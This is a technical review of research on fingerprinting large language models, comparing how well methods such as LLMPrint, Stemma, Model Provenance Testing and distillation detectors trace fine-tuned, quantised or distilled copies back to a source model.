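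These digests seem to carry information about ancestry. When Hu and colleagues tested DistDNA on 86 commercial API services, it identified 448 of 516 digests correctly, and 63 of its 68 errors confused models in the same family. Models in a family can resemble each other because they share weights or because one developer trained them on similar data. Hu and colleagues warn that any claim of copied weights needs evidence beyond similar answers.

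## Does a model's digest survive fine-tuning?

A fine-tuned copy may keep most of its answers because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A slight change alters an answer only if the model was close to giving a different one. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "Paris" 95% of the time and "Lyon" 1% of the time. Training it on legal documents may shift both figures a little, but "Paris" will remain the most likely answer. If the figures were 41% and 40%, almost any training could put "Lyon" ahead.

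Good probes are hard to choose. Unrelated models often share the answers a model is most confident in, while the answers it picks by a narrow margin are more distinctive but easier for fine-tuning to change.

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning also make digests harder to match, because they can change the style of nearly every answer. A pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, might continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". After instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests and replies, it might respond with a full sentence beginning with "The". Reinforcement learning rewards replies that people or automatic checks score highly, and can change their length, tone and layout again. The model can still name the capital, but a digest of the first words of its answers would no longer match.

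Wu and colleagues tested LLM DNA on fine-tuned models but did not compare two runs of the original model, so their test did not settle whether a digest survives fine-tuning. Larger tests have produced sharply conflicting results.

### LeaFBench: a broad test

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to test fingerprinting methods on changes commonly made to models before deployment. It starts with seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, ranging from 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, and derives 149 model instances from them in 13 categories. An instance is a model together with its settings, so several instances can share the same weights.

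| Category | Instances |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained models | 6 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 7 |
| Fine-tuned models | 18 |
| Models fine-tuned through a small set of weights | 9 |
| Quantised models | 9 |
| Merged models | 9 |
| Models trained on another model's outputs | 7 |
| General system prompts | 14 |
| Role-playing prompts | 14 |
| Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning | 14 |
| Different sampling settings | 21 |
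| Retrieval of documents | 7 |
| Simple attempts at evasion | 14 |

The first seven categories contain 65 sets of weights. The other 84 instances are instruction-tuned models served in different ways. For the evasion category, Shao and colleagues either had a small model rewrite each question or added random noise to the scores from which the served model picks its next token.

They used 13 of the models as sources and compared each with all 149 instances, for a total of 1,937 pairs. About one pair in seven was related. They tested eight methods, of which four need only black-box access:

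- LLMmap sends a few hand-written questions and uses a trained neural network to turn the answers into a list of numbers.
- Model Equality Testing checks whether two models' answers could come from the same distribution.
- Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting, a simple method that Shao and colleagues devised for comparison, averages the embeddings of a model's answers.
- TRAP searches for a string of tokens that makes the source give a particular answer, such as a chosen number, and checks whether the suspect gives it too.

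The table compares them with HuRef and PDF, which examine the weights directly. All the figures are AUCs except those in the last column.

| Method | All pairs | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned | Merged | Quantised | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 0.682 | 0.535 | 0.579 | 0.551 | 25.3% |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.654 | 0.725 | 0.505 | 0.568 | 0.589 | 35.6% |
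| Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting | 0.581 | 0.631 | 0.542 | 0.578 | 0.534 | 28.2% |
| TRAP | 0.712 | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.743 | 22.7% |
| HuRef (white-box) | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 94.3% |
| PDF (white-box) | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.2% |

On fine-tuned models, three of the four black-box methods did little better than guessing. They did similarly on models fine-tuned by training only a small set of weights, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.66. Changing the prompt or settings lowered their AUCs less, to between 0.57 and 0.77.

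The instruction-tuned column makes the methods look better than they are because LeaFBench also pairs each source with itself, so seven of the column's 13 related pairs compare a model with an identical copy. Overall accuracy is also misleading. Model Equality Testing classified 89.2% of all pairs correctly, but calling every pair unrelated would be right about 86% of the time.

HuRef and PDF show that fine-tuning left the weights easy to recognise. PDF, for example, compares how the spread of certain weights changes from layer to layer. The black-box methods failed because the features they measured reflected little of this similarity. Model Equality Testing was almost bound to miss it, because the test is designed to check whether an API serves exactly the advertised model, and a fine-tuned copy should fail that check.

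TRAP's AUC was also higher when the source model was instruction-tuned (0.78 to 0.89) than when it was only pre-trained (0.50 to 0.71). Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more predictably and so have clearer fingerprints.

### ZeroPrint: how answers respond to small changes

Two models that give similar answers to a question may still react differently when its wording changes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used this idea to design ZeroPrint, which works as follows:

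1. Take the first 20 words of two programming problems and ask the model to complete the code.
2. Make four variants of each problem by replacing three words with similar ones. In one variant, "True" became "Fact" and "fly" became "flies".
3. Send each of the ten versions 20 times and average the embeddings of the answers.
4. For each variant, calculate how far the embeddings of the question and the average answer moved from those of the original problem.
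5. Estimate a matrix *J* that converts movements of the question into movements of the answer.

If Δ*x* is the question's movement and Δ*y* the answer's, ZeroPrint chooses the *J* that minimises:

Σ ‖Δ*y* − *J*Δ*x*‖² + α‖*J*‖²

The first term measures how badly *J* predicts the answers' movements. The second keeps the entries of *J* small, which prevents wild estimates when there is very little data, as there is here. With embeddings of 768 numbers, *J* has almost 590,000 entries, and each problem supplies only four movements to estimate them from. ZeroPrint averages the two problems' matrices to make the digest, and compares models by the correlation between their digests.

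The paper supports this design with a theorem about Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. It applies to a single unit of a neural network with output *Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*), where *X* is the input, *W* is a weight, *K* is a constant and *f* is a curved function. Under a simplifying approximation, the rate at which *Y* changes with *X* carries at least four times as much information about *W* as *Y* itself does.

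The theorem applies to a single unit whose exact rate of change is known, whereas ZeroPrint roughly estimates the rate of change of an entire model. The theorem also concerns only how distinctive a fingerprint is, and gives no reason to expect the fingerprint to survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights, and a feature that carries more information about a weight responds more strongly when that weight changes.

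On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.720, barely above TRAP's 0.712. At a 1% false positive rate, ZeroPrint found 36.6% of related pairs, compared with TRAP's 22.7%. Using 14 variants of each problem raised the AUC to 0.778 but tripled the number of queries from 200 to 600.

### Model Provenance Testing: agreement on the next token

Model Provenance Testing (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often the suspect and the source continue a text with the same token. Any two competent models will often agree, so the method also measures how often independently trained control models agree with the source, and tests whether the suspect agrees significantly more often.

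Suppose an owner sends 5,000 openings to each model. The suspect agrees with the source on 52% of them, and the best control model agrees on 47%. With that many openings, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point, so a five-point gap is very unlikely to be an accident. Comparing the suspect with several control models makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance, and the method has to allow for this.

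A statistically significant result here shows only that the suspect resembles the source more than the chosen controls do. A model trained independently on much of the source's training data could also pass the test, unless one of the controls resembled the source as closely.

In September 2026, *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues) tested the method on 176 models from 16 families, each consisting of a base model and its descendants according to Hugging Face records. The method recognised 146 of the 160 descendants, or 91%. Comparing each descendant with the base models of the other 15 families produced one false match in 2,400. On this evidence, behaviour survives fine-tuning very well.

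### LLMPrint: choices between two words

LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, creates its own close choices between words. Each probe begins with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with 20 nonsense-looking tokens. A search program adjusts these tokens until the source model is about equally likely to output either of two chosen words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog". Each of the digest's 300 bits records which word in one pair the model is more likely to output.

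The search needs the source's internal scores for the words, which its owner has. Let *m* be the first word's score minus the second's. The search tries to minimise the sum of two penalties. The first is:

log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + α|*m*|

The logarithm falls as the source scores the first word higher relative to the second, while the other term rises as the gap between their scores widens. With the paper's setting of α = 0.5, the penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when a probe produces an exact tie. It is 0.81 if the first word leads by one and 1.81 if it trails by one.

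The second penalty disappears once the first word is more likely than all the words outside the pair combined. Fine-tuning may then change whether the model outputs "cat" or "dog", but is unlikely to make it output any other word.

To test a suspect model through an API, the owner sends each probe 100 times (30,000 queries in all) and records which word comes up more often. The threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average agreement between the source and 13 unrelated models. If agreement follows a bell curve, about 5% of unrelated models should exceed it.

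The main test used 693 variants of five models, taken from Hugging Face. For each source, the other four models' variants served as the unrelated models. These are the results with black-box access:

| Source model | Post-trained derivatives found | Quantised copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% of 90 | 83.3% of 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.3% of 103 | 98.4% of 64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.8% of 48 | 81.2% of 69 |
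| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96.1% of 102 | 88.9% of 63 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 86.7% of 120 | 90.0% of 10 |

Post-training covers fine-tuning and any other training after the original run. The false positive rate was zero in eight of the ten tests and at most 1.5% in the others. LLMPrint also found 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama 3 8B.

For three of the five sources, quantised copies were harder to recognise than post-trained ones, although quantisation is meant to preserve a model's behaviour. This may be because rounding errors can reverse near-ties.

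Derivatives differed from the source on about 40% of bits on average, compared with 86% for unrelated models. Each bit is unreliable, but the digest works because 300 bits are enough to tell the two groups apart. The 86% is puzzling, because unrelated models with no particular preference between the words should disagree with the source on about half the bits.

The paper attributes most missed derivatives to damage from post-training. On MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the Mistral derivatives that LLMPrint missed scored about 22 percentage points lower than the original, but the missed DeepSeek derivatives lost only about five points. The paper also compares the missed derivatives only with the originals, so it does not show that the detected derivatives declined less.

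The false positive rate also may not always stay near zero. Sending each probe 200 times instead of 100 raised it to 9.3% for Llama 3 8B. Extra samples should make each bit more accurate, so the increase suggests that the result is sensitive to the settings.

A thief could also use fine-tuning to remove the fingerprint. In one experiment, attackers took derivatives that LLMPrint had detected and trained them to reverse their preferences between the words in each pair. LLMPrint then detected none of the models when the attackers knew the exact probes, 16.7% when they knew the method and its settings but not the word pairs, and 96.7% when they knew only the general idea. The owner therefore needs to keep the probes secret, but testing a suspect model reveals them to its operator.

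### Stemma: shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) took the opposite approach and looked for questions on which the source model is firm but wrong. A firm answer should be more likely to survive fine-tuning, and unrelated models are less likely to share a particular mistake than a correct answer. Multiple-choice questions also remove most differences of style, because a terse reply and a chatty one can both give option B.

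Stemma chooses its probes in four steps:

1. It gives the source 3,000 MMLU questions, each with four possible answers. It asks every question four times and rotates the answers so that each appears once under each letter.
2. It keeps a question if the source picks the same wrong answer at least three times out of four. The source must also give that answer a higher score on average than the strongest alternative.
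3. It discards the question if an unrelated model, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, picks the same wrong answer more than once in four attempts.
4. It ranks the remaining questions and keeps the best 40.

The ranking uses the source's average lead for its chosen answer, *r*, and the share of attempts in which the unrelated model chose the same answer, *b*. Stemma converts each to *z*, the number of standard deviations above the average for the remaining questions, and calculates:

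score = *z*(*r*) − 0.5 × *z*(*b*)

It limits *z*(*r*) to between −2 and 2 so that a few very firm answers do not dominate. A question whose lead is one standard deviation above average and whose *b* is one standard deviation below average would score 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

To test a suspect model, Stemma tries six ways of presenting questions and chooses the one that most reliably produces a clear answer. It then asks the 40 probes in all four arrangements, which gives 160 replies. The similarity score is the share of these replies that match the source's wrong answers. A reply that names no option counts as a mismatch.

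Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained separately. On 40 random MMLU questions, the instruction-tuned version chose the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 questions that Stemma selected, the instruction-tuned version agreed 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B agreed 10 times, about as often as random guessing would.

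The full test covered 56 models from seven families. Each family included a pre-trained model, its instruction-tuned version and six other variants produced by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and, in all but one family, distillation from another model. The pre-trained and instruction-tuned models were the sources. Comparing each of these 14 with the other 55 models gave 770 pairs, of which 98 were related.

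| Method | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Stemma found 86 of the 98 related pairs while flagging no more than six of the 672 unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues then changed how they selected the 40 questions, to see which steps mattered:

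| Selection of questions | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random, from those the source answers wrongly | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random, from those that pass every filter | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The 40 with the highest scores | 0.967 | 87.8% |

The last two rows again show that AUC can be a poor guide to performance at a low false positive rate. Ranking the questions raised the AUC by only 0.019 but found another 20 of the 98 related pairs.

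A second test changed how the models ran but not their weights. Zhang and colleagues created 77 variants of the instruction-tuned models by adding system prompts, role-playing instructions, retrieved documents or requests for step-by-step reasoning, or by changing the sampling settings. Stemma's AUC was 0.995, and it found 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. Its lower scores in the main test are therefore probably due more to changes in the weights than to changes in the prompt.

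These results are the best evidence so far that a small behavioural digest can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but they come from only seven families. The two sources in each family share six of their seven related models, so the 98 related pairs are not independent, and one unusual family could noticeably change the result.

Another weakness of Stemma is that it relies on mistakes, so fine-tuning that teaches a model the correct answers removes the matches. A thief who suspected that an owner was using Stemma could train the stolen model on MMLU, which is public, and might improve the product by doing so. Zhang and colleagues did not test such attacks. They suggest drawing probes from several collections or from private questions, and warn against using a match as the only basis for an accusation.

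### Why the results conflict

Model Provenance Testing recognised 91% of descendants in Li and colleagues' test but did little better than guessing in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from prompt format.

Someone can send a model a raw prompt, which contains only the text to continue, or use a chat template, which adds the hidden text typical of chat services. Qwen2.5's template, for instance, tells the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. Zhang and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations, so the pre-trained sources received raw prompts while 48 of the 56 models received chat prompts. They then repeated the experiment with raw prompts for every model. The percentages are again for 1% false positives:

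| Sources and prompts | Model Provenance Testing | Stemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained sources, recommended prompts | 0.461 (2.0% found) | 0.964 (91.8% found) |
| Instruction-tuned sources, recommended prompts | 0.722 (32.7% found) | 0.970 (85.7% found) |
| All sources, recommended prompts | 0.556 (19.4% found) | 0.967 (87.8% found) |
| All sources, raw prompts for every model | 0.988 (81.6% found) | 0.965 (89.8% found) |

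The AUC of 0.461 in the first row means that unrelated models tended to agree with the source slightly more than its derivatives did, because the test was measuring prompt format more than ancestry. Almost all the derivatives of the pre-trained sources received chat prompts and probably began a reply, whereas the source continued the text. Unrelated pre-trained models received raw prompts, as the source did, so they also continued the text.

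When all prompts were raw, Model Provenance Testing had a higher AUC than Stemma but found fewer related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Li and colleagues' result is much closer to this result, which suggests they compared the models under similar conditions. A difference in prompt format might also help explain why the black-box methods in LeaFBench did worse with pre-trained sources.

An owner investigating an API can rarely send raw prompts, as Yax and colleagues found with most closed models. The owner can also use a chat template for the source model, but the second row shows that this solves only part of the problem. The relevant figures for a stolen chat model are therefore closer to 0.722 than to 0.988.

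Zhang and colleagues also scored pairs differently, ranking them by plain agreement rate without a comparison with control models. Some sources agree more with other models in general, so the same rate may be suspicious for one source and normal for another. Their raw-prompt results show signs of this problem. Model Provenance Testing found 87.8% of related pairs for pre-trained sources and 93.9% for instruction-tuned ones, but only 81.6% when a single threshold was used for both. With control models, the owner could set a suitable threshold for each source.

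LLMPrint's results conflict even more. Its AUC was at least 0.94 in its own black-box tests but 0.516 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They estimated that the full method would take more than 240 days on one graphics processor, so they used 100 probes instead of 300 and 200 search steps per probe instead of 1,000. Fewer steps alone should not have lowered the AUC this much, since LLMPrint identified 91% of Llama 3 8B's post-trained derivatives after 200 steps in its own tests. Prompt format explains at most part of the gap, since raw prompts raised the AUC only to 0.625, and nobody has yet explained the rest.

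The choice of unrelated models can also make a test easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues included three separate families of Qwen models, which have similar designs and training and account for 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs. LLMPrint's five sources differ more from one another, and most come from different developers. The LLMPrint paper tested LLMmap by having it match each model to one of these sources. LLMmap correctly recognised 78.9% of Llama 3 8B's post-trained derivatives, with a false positive rate of 8.2%, but it was close to guessing on LeaFBench's fine-tuned models.

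Finally, the methods need different kinds of access. ZeroPrint and Model Provenance Testing can treat the source as a black box, while LLMPrint, TRAP and Stemma build probes from its internal scores, an advantage that an owner would realistically have. Access to the suspect's token probabilities, which some APIs reveal, had mixed effects on LLMPrint. It raised detection of SmolLM2 135M's post-trained derivatives from 86.7% to 96.7%, and of Qwen3 8B's quantised copies from 81.2% to 95.7%, but lowered detection of Mistral 7B's quantised copies from 98.4% to 90.6%.

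The number of queries is a more serious practical limit:

| Method | Queries to the suspect |
|---|---|
| Stemma | 160, plus a few hundred to choose the prompt format |
| ZeroPrint | 200 |
| Model Provenance Testing, as Zhang and colleagues ran it | 5,000 |
| LLMPrint | 30,000 |

### Long reinforcement learning and larger models

Frontier laboratories use long runs of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and other skills, and a well-funded thief might do the same to a stolen model. None of these results isolates the effect of such a run. Li and colleagues tested 160 descendants, 30 of which had undergone reinforcement learning or related training on preferences, but the published total does not separate them. The method missed 14 descendants in total, so even if all 14 were among the 30, it would have recognised 16 of the 30. This is some evidence that a digest can survive such training,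 though these public models may have had much less of it than a laboratory would use.

Stemma's results for pre-trained sources are indirect evidence that a digest can survive fine-tuning. Stemma found 45 of 49 related pairs, and most of those derivatives had gone through a developer's full instruction tuning, which often includes some reinforcement learning. A longer training run that taught the model many new facts or better reasoning could still correct the mistakes Stemma relies on.

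Most of the tests used models with 14 billion weights or fewer. LLMPrint's additional tests covered Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion. With black-box access, LLMPrint detected 90.1% of Phi-4's 91 post-trained derivatives and 92.6% of GPT-OSS-20B's 121. It also detected about nine in ten of their quantised copies and made no false matches in either test. Detection therefore did not get worse as models grew from 135 million to 20 billion weights.

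A frontier model that takes up terabytes of storage is still at least 25 times the size of GPT-OSS-20B, which would need about 40 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Size is a particular problem for Stemma because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on MMLU and so provides fewer possible probes, which means its owner would need harder questions. Zhang and colleagues tried MMLU-Pro, a harder version, on their existing models and identified 85.7% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, almost as many as with MMLU.

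## Can a digest tell a distilled model from a copy of the weights?

Stemma recognises a fine-tuned copy by the source model's characteristic mistakes, but a student model trained on thousands of a teacher's answers may also share the teacher's mistakes and way of laying out a proof, without containing any of the teacher's weights. An owner who finds that a suspect model behaves like its own therefore has to rule out distillation before alleging weight theft.

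### Models with two parents

The public model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B arguably has two parents. The company DeepSeek started with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and trained them further on answers from its own, much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which is the source of much of the new model's behaviour.

Benchmarks of descent usually count only the parent that supplied the weights. Shao and colleagues include distilled models in LeaFBench, but group them by the base model they started from. Zhang and colleagues do the same in their test of Stemma. For example, they count one model as related to its base, Mistral 7B, though its name suggests it was trained on answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model. Distilled models make up 12 of the 98 related pairs in the Stemma test, but none of their teachers appears to be among the 14 sources. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether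 Stemma would match a student to its teacher.

*AttnDiff* (2026) reports that its fingerprint, based on a model's internal attention patterns, survives distillation, with similarity scores of at least 0.9873 for four distilled models. However, it compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with Qwen2.5-14B, not with DeepSeek-R1. The high score shows that a trace of the Qwen weights survived further training, which is a result about fine-tuning.

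Other researchers treat the teacher as the parent. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests PROSE, an ownership fingerprint that appears in a model's answers to one kind of question. Each student was trained on a teacher model's answers to 1,000 questions, a varying number of them school maths problems and the rest general instructions. When the training set contained no maths, none of 100 maths test questions produced the fingerprint. When it contained 50 maths problems, 57 of the test questions did, well above the 22 required to declare ownership. The paper presents this as a success, but in a case about stolen weights it would be a false alarm.

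Whether a benchmark labels teacher-student pairs as related can noticeably change a method's score. Stemma matched 86 of 98 related pairs and at most six of 672 unrelated ones. Suppose the benchmark had also contained 12 teacher-student pairs and Stemma had matched them all. Labelling those pairs as related would raise its detection rate from 87.8% to 89.1%. Labelling them as unrelated would raise its false positive rate from at most 0.9% to at most 2.6%.

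*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats copied weights and unauthorised distillation as separate infringements. To detect distillation, an owner then needs a test specifically for the teacher model's influence.

### Measuring a teacher's influence

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, start from the fact that training on a model's answers makes similar answers more probable. Probability alone is a poor guide, because some models write text that any other model finds easy to predict. They therefore compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself, called the reference:

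1. Send a set of public questions to each candidate teacher and collect the answers.
2. Calculate how probable the suspect finds each token of those answers.
3. Do the same with the reference.
4. Name the candidate whose answers have become more probable by the largest amount.

Let ℓ be the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token of an answer. A lower ℓ means that the model finds the answer less surprising. The score for each answer is:

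score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(suspect)

In an invented example, teacher A's answers are short and predictable. Their ℓ is 0.45 for the reference and 0.40 for the suspect, so the score is 0.05. Teacher B's answers are more unusual, with an ℓ of 1.00 for the reference and 0.70 for the suspect, so the score is 0.30. The scores suggest that B is the teacher, because its answers became much less surprising after the suspect's latest training. Using only the suspect's ℓ would favour A, because 0.40 is lower than 0.70.

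Rawat and colleagues describe this as black-box access, but the suspect's API has to reveal the probability its model assigns to text that another model wrote. An API that returns only the model's own answers is not enough. To choose a suitable reference, the auditor also has to know or guess which model the suspect started from.

### Identifying the right teacher

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on answers from three teachers. They used two collections of mainly mathematical questions, with about 1,000 answers per student. This produced 24 students, of which they kept the 19 that had become better at maths. The method then had to pick each student's teacher from four candidates:

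| Method | Students of Llama 3.3 70B | Students of Qwen3-8B | Students of GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Similarity of the answers' embeddings | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Probability under the suspect alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability relative to the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row gives reason for caution about digests built from answer embeddings, such as LLM DNA. A method that always answered "Llama" would score 100%, 0% and 0%, so the 100% in the first column probably does not reflect any ability to recognise Llama's students.

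In one test, the relative score could already identify a student's teacher after 32 training examples. It also identified all 19 teachers when the auditor asked programming questions instead of maths questions.

Accuracy was more sensitive to the choice of reference. For instruction-tuned Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, it was 100% with an instruction-tuned reference and 0% with one that was only pre-trained. With the pre-trained reference, the score also measures everything the student learned during instruction tuning, which can hide the teacher's contribution.

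Unusual instructions to the teacher also made it harder to identify. Rawat and colleagues asked Llama to answer in a special format, trained four students on its answers, and tested them without the format. The method identified the teacher of only two students. When the researchers first showed the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers, so that they would imitate its style, the method identified the teacher of three.

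The method also worked on seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, six of which came from DeepSeek itself. The researchers did not know the models' exact training data, but the method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidate teachers every time.

That success depended on having DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, the text it writes before its final answers. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it, so the test left out most of what its students had learned to imitate.

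An owner checking for students of its model has that model's reasoning traces. But the method also compares the owner's model with rival teachers, and many commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning. A rival whose full traces are hidden will tend to score too low, which makes the owner's model seem more likely to be the teacher.

### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

Like DistDNA, the method returns a best match even when the right model is missing from the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore report distillation only if the gap between the two highest average scores is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of questions, and the best match is the same teacher on both.

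To measure false detections, they removed each student's real teacher from the list and checked whether the method accused one of the others:

| Models tested | Real teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused after removing the real one |
|---|---|---|
| 19 controlled students, threshold set using other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same students, threshold set without their teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
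| Seven public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The right threshold depends heavily on the teacher. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, which produce long reasoning traces, left a strong signal, and the method detected all 12 of their students. It detected only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not produce such traces. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for the others, and all five false detections involved students of the two reasoning models.

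An owner may be able to avoid this by training several students on its own model's answers and using them to set the threshold. A more serious gap is that every model in the second column of results was a distilled student whose teacher was missing from the list. The experiment included no independently trained models, so it did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag one as distilled.

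The method's tiny p-values do not fill that gap, because they are evidence only against a random ranking. For some students, the real teacher had the top score on all 200 questions, which a random ranking would produce less than once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. But an accused developer would argue that its model and the owner's had learned from similar text.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models with disputed or unknown origins. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with a preview version of QwQ-32B as the reference. The dates fit, since DeepSeek-R1 came out between the two versions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had no suitable predecessor, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but the researchers call this result highly uncertain.

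A second test looked for the unusual characters that OpenAI's o1 tends to use. It measured whether a suspect had come to prefer o1's answers with those characters intact over the same answers with the characters spelled out as codes. Four students deliberately trained on o1 showed a preference of 0.057 to 0.073, and models with no known link to o1 reached at most 0.037. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.937, nearly 13 times the highest student score. This may partly reflect a poor reference, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

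These results mostly concern students that learned from a single teacher's answers in the last stage of training. Rawat and colleagues also found a teacher's signal in X-Coder, a programming model trained on data from several teachers, but they leave proper study of such cases to later work. They do not know which model the method would identify as the teacher if one model wrote the training text and another rewrote it.

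### Comparing how experts divide the work

In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for signs of distillation in a model's internal organisation. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In DeepSeek-R1, for instance, each token goes to eight of 256 experts.

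The method describes a model in two ways. Specialisation is how often each expert handles each subject, and collaboration is how often each pair of experts works on the same token. The numbering of experts is arbitrary, so the method first finds the numbering that makes two models look most alike. It then measures a distance *d* for each description and calculates:

score = −(*d*(specialisation) + *d*(collaboration)) / 2

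A higher score means that the two models divide the work more similarly.

An outsider cannot see the router of a model behind an API, and some models have no experts. For these cases, Li and colleagues designed Shadow-MoE. They collected a model's answers to 280 prompts, trained an open mixture-of-experts model called Moonlight as a stand-in to imitate those answers, and examined Moonlight's router. Repeating this for the teacher and each suspect gives descriptions that can be compared.

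The test used nine pairs of small models, each covering one area such as physics or programming. The method had to identify which model in each pair had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It scored 94% using a stand-in for the teacher alone, and 100% using stand-ins for the students as well.

The 94% is an average over four groups of subjects, two of which contain a single pair. The method chose correctly in eight of the nine pairs, or 89%. Even nine out of nine is limited evidence, and the task was easier than a real investigation because exactly one model in each pair was a student. An owner with a single suspect model would need a threshold, which the experiment did not test.

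DeepSeek-R1 was also the only teacher. The other model in each pair had no teacher, so the method may have recognised the general style of a reasoning model rather than DeepSeek-R1 in particular. Li and colleagues found that general instructions separated the pairs better than maths or programming questions did, which fits this explanation. When both models are behind APIs, the stand-ins learn about them only from 280 written answers. Shadow-MoE is then comparing text indirectly, and cannot show how either model's own router behaves.

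In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) likewise try to identify which of several candidate models taught a student, but they study models that classify or generate images. They framed the task as a choice among candidates partly because that needs no threshold. Their method requires white-box access to the student.

### Watermarks that pass to students

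An owner can get much stronger evidence of distillation by watermarking the model's text in advance. Some watermarking software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to guide the random choice of each new token. The text looks normal to anyone without the key, because every token appears as likely as before. A student trained on enough of this text can pick up a faint trace of the key. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

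Earlier detectors counted how often a suspect used the tokens that the key favoured. Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, found a more sensitive method:

1. Ask the suspect about 1,900 questions and keep the first 512 tokens of each answer.
2. Feed the answers to a small, fixed model and calculate its gradient, the change to its weights that would make those answers more likely.
3. Generate text from the teacher with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and calculate a gradient for each key.
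4. Remove the parts of the gradients that ordinary, unwatermarked models have in common.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients point in the same direction as the suspect's.

The p-value comes directly from the real key's position:

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 1,000

If the real key comes first, *p* is 0.001. If four decoys beat it, *p* is 0.005.

In this test, a model that never saw the watermarked text is no more likely to favour the real key than any decoy, however similar its other training data, so the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The owner therefore does not have to estimate how often shared training data produces a false match, as they would with a fingerprint.

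Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models from 24 starting models on watermarked maths answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The earlier detector caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases.

They argue that the method mainly misses students that failed to learn maths, so evading it means giving up the benefit of distillation. Qwen3-8B-Base is an exception. Its students answered 87% of a set of school maths problems correctly, but the method detected only 24% of those students with the three-token watermark.

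Watermarked text also has to make up much of the student's training data. With the three-token version and a false positive rate of 1%, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked. The detection rate exceeded 90% when the share reached 75%. The owner must also ask questions on the subject the student was trained on. For students trained on maths, the detection rate was 83% on questions from the same collection, 4% on programming and 1% on general chat.

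Neither storing each weight in eight bits nor further reinforcement learning affected the results much, but ordinary fine-tuning did. After more training on unwatermarked reasoning text, the black-box method detected only 1% to 2% of students at a 1% false positive rate. A white-box test still detected 82% to 97% of them, but it used the student's own training data, which an owner would rarely have. So a careful developer could probably hide the watermark from an outside auditor without removing it from the model.

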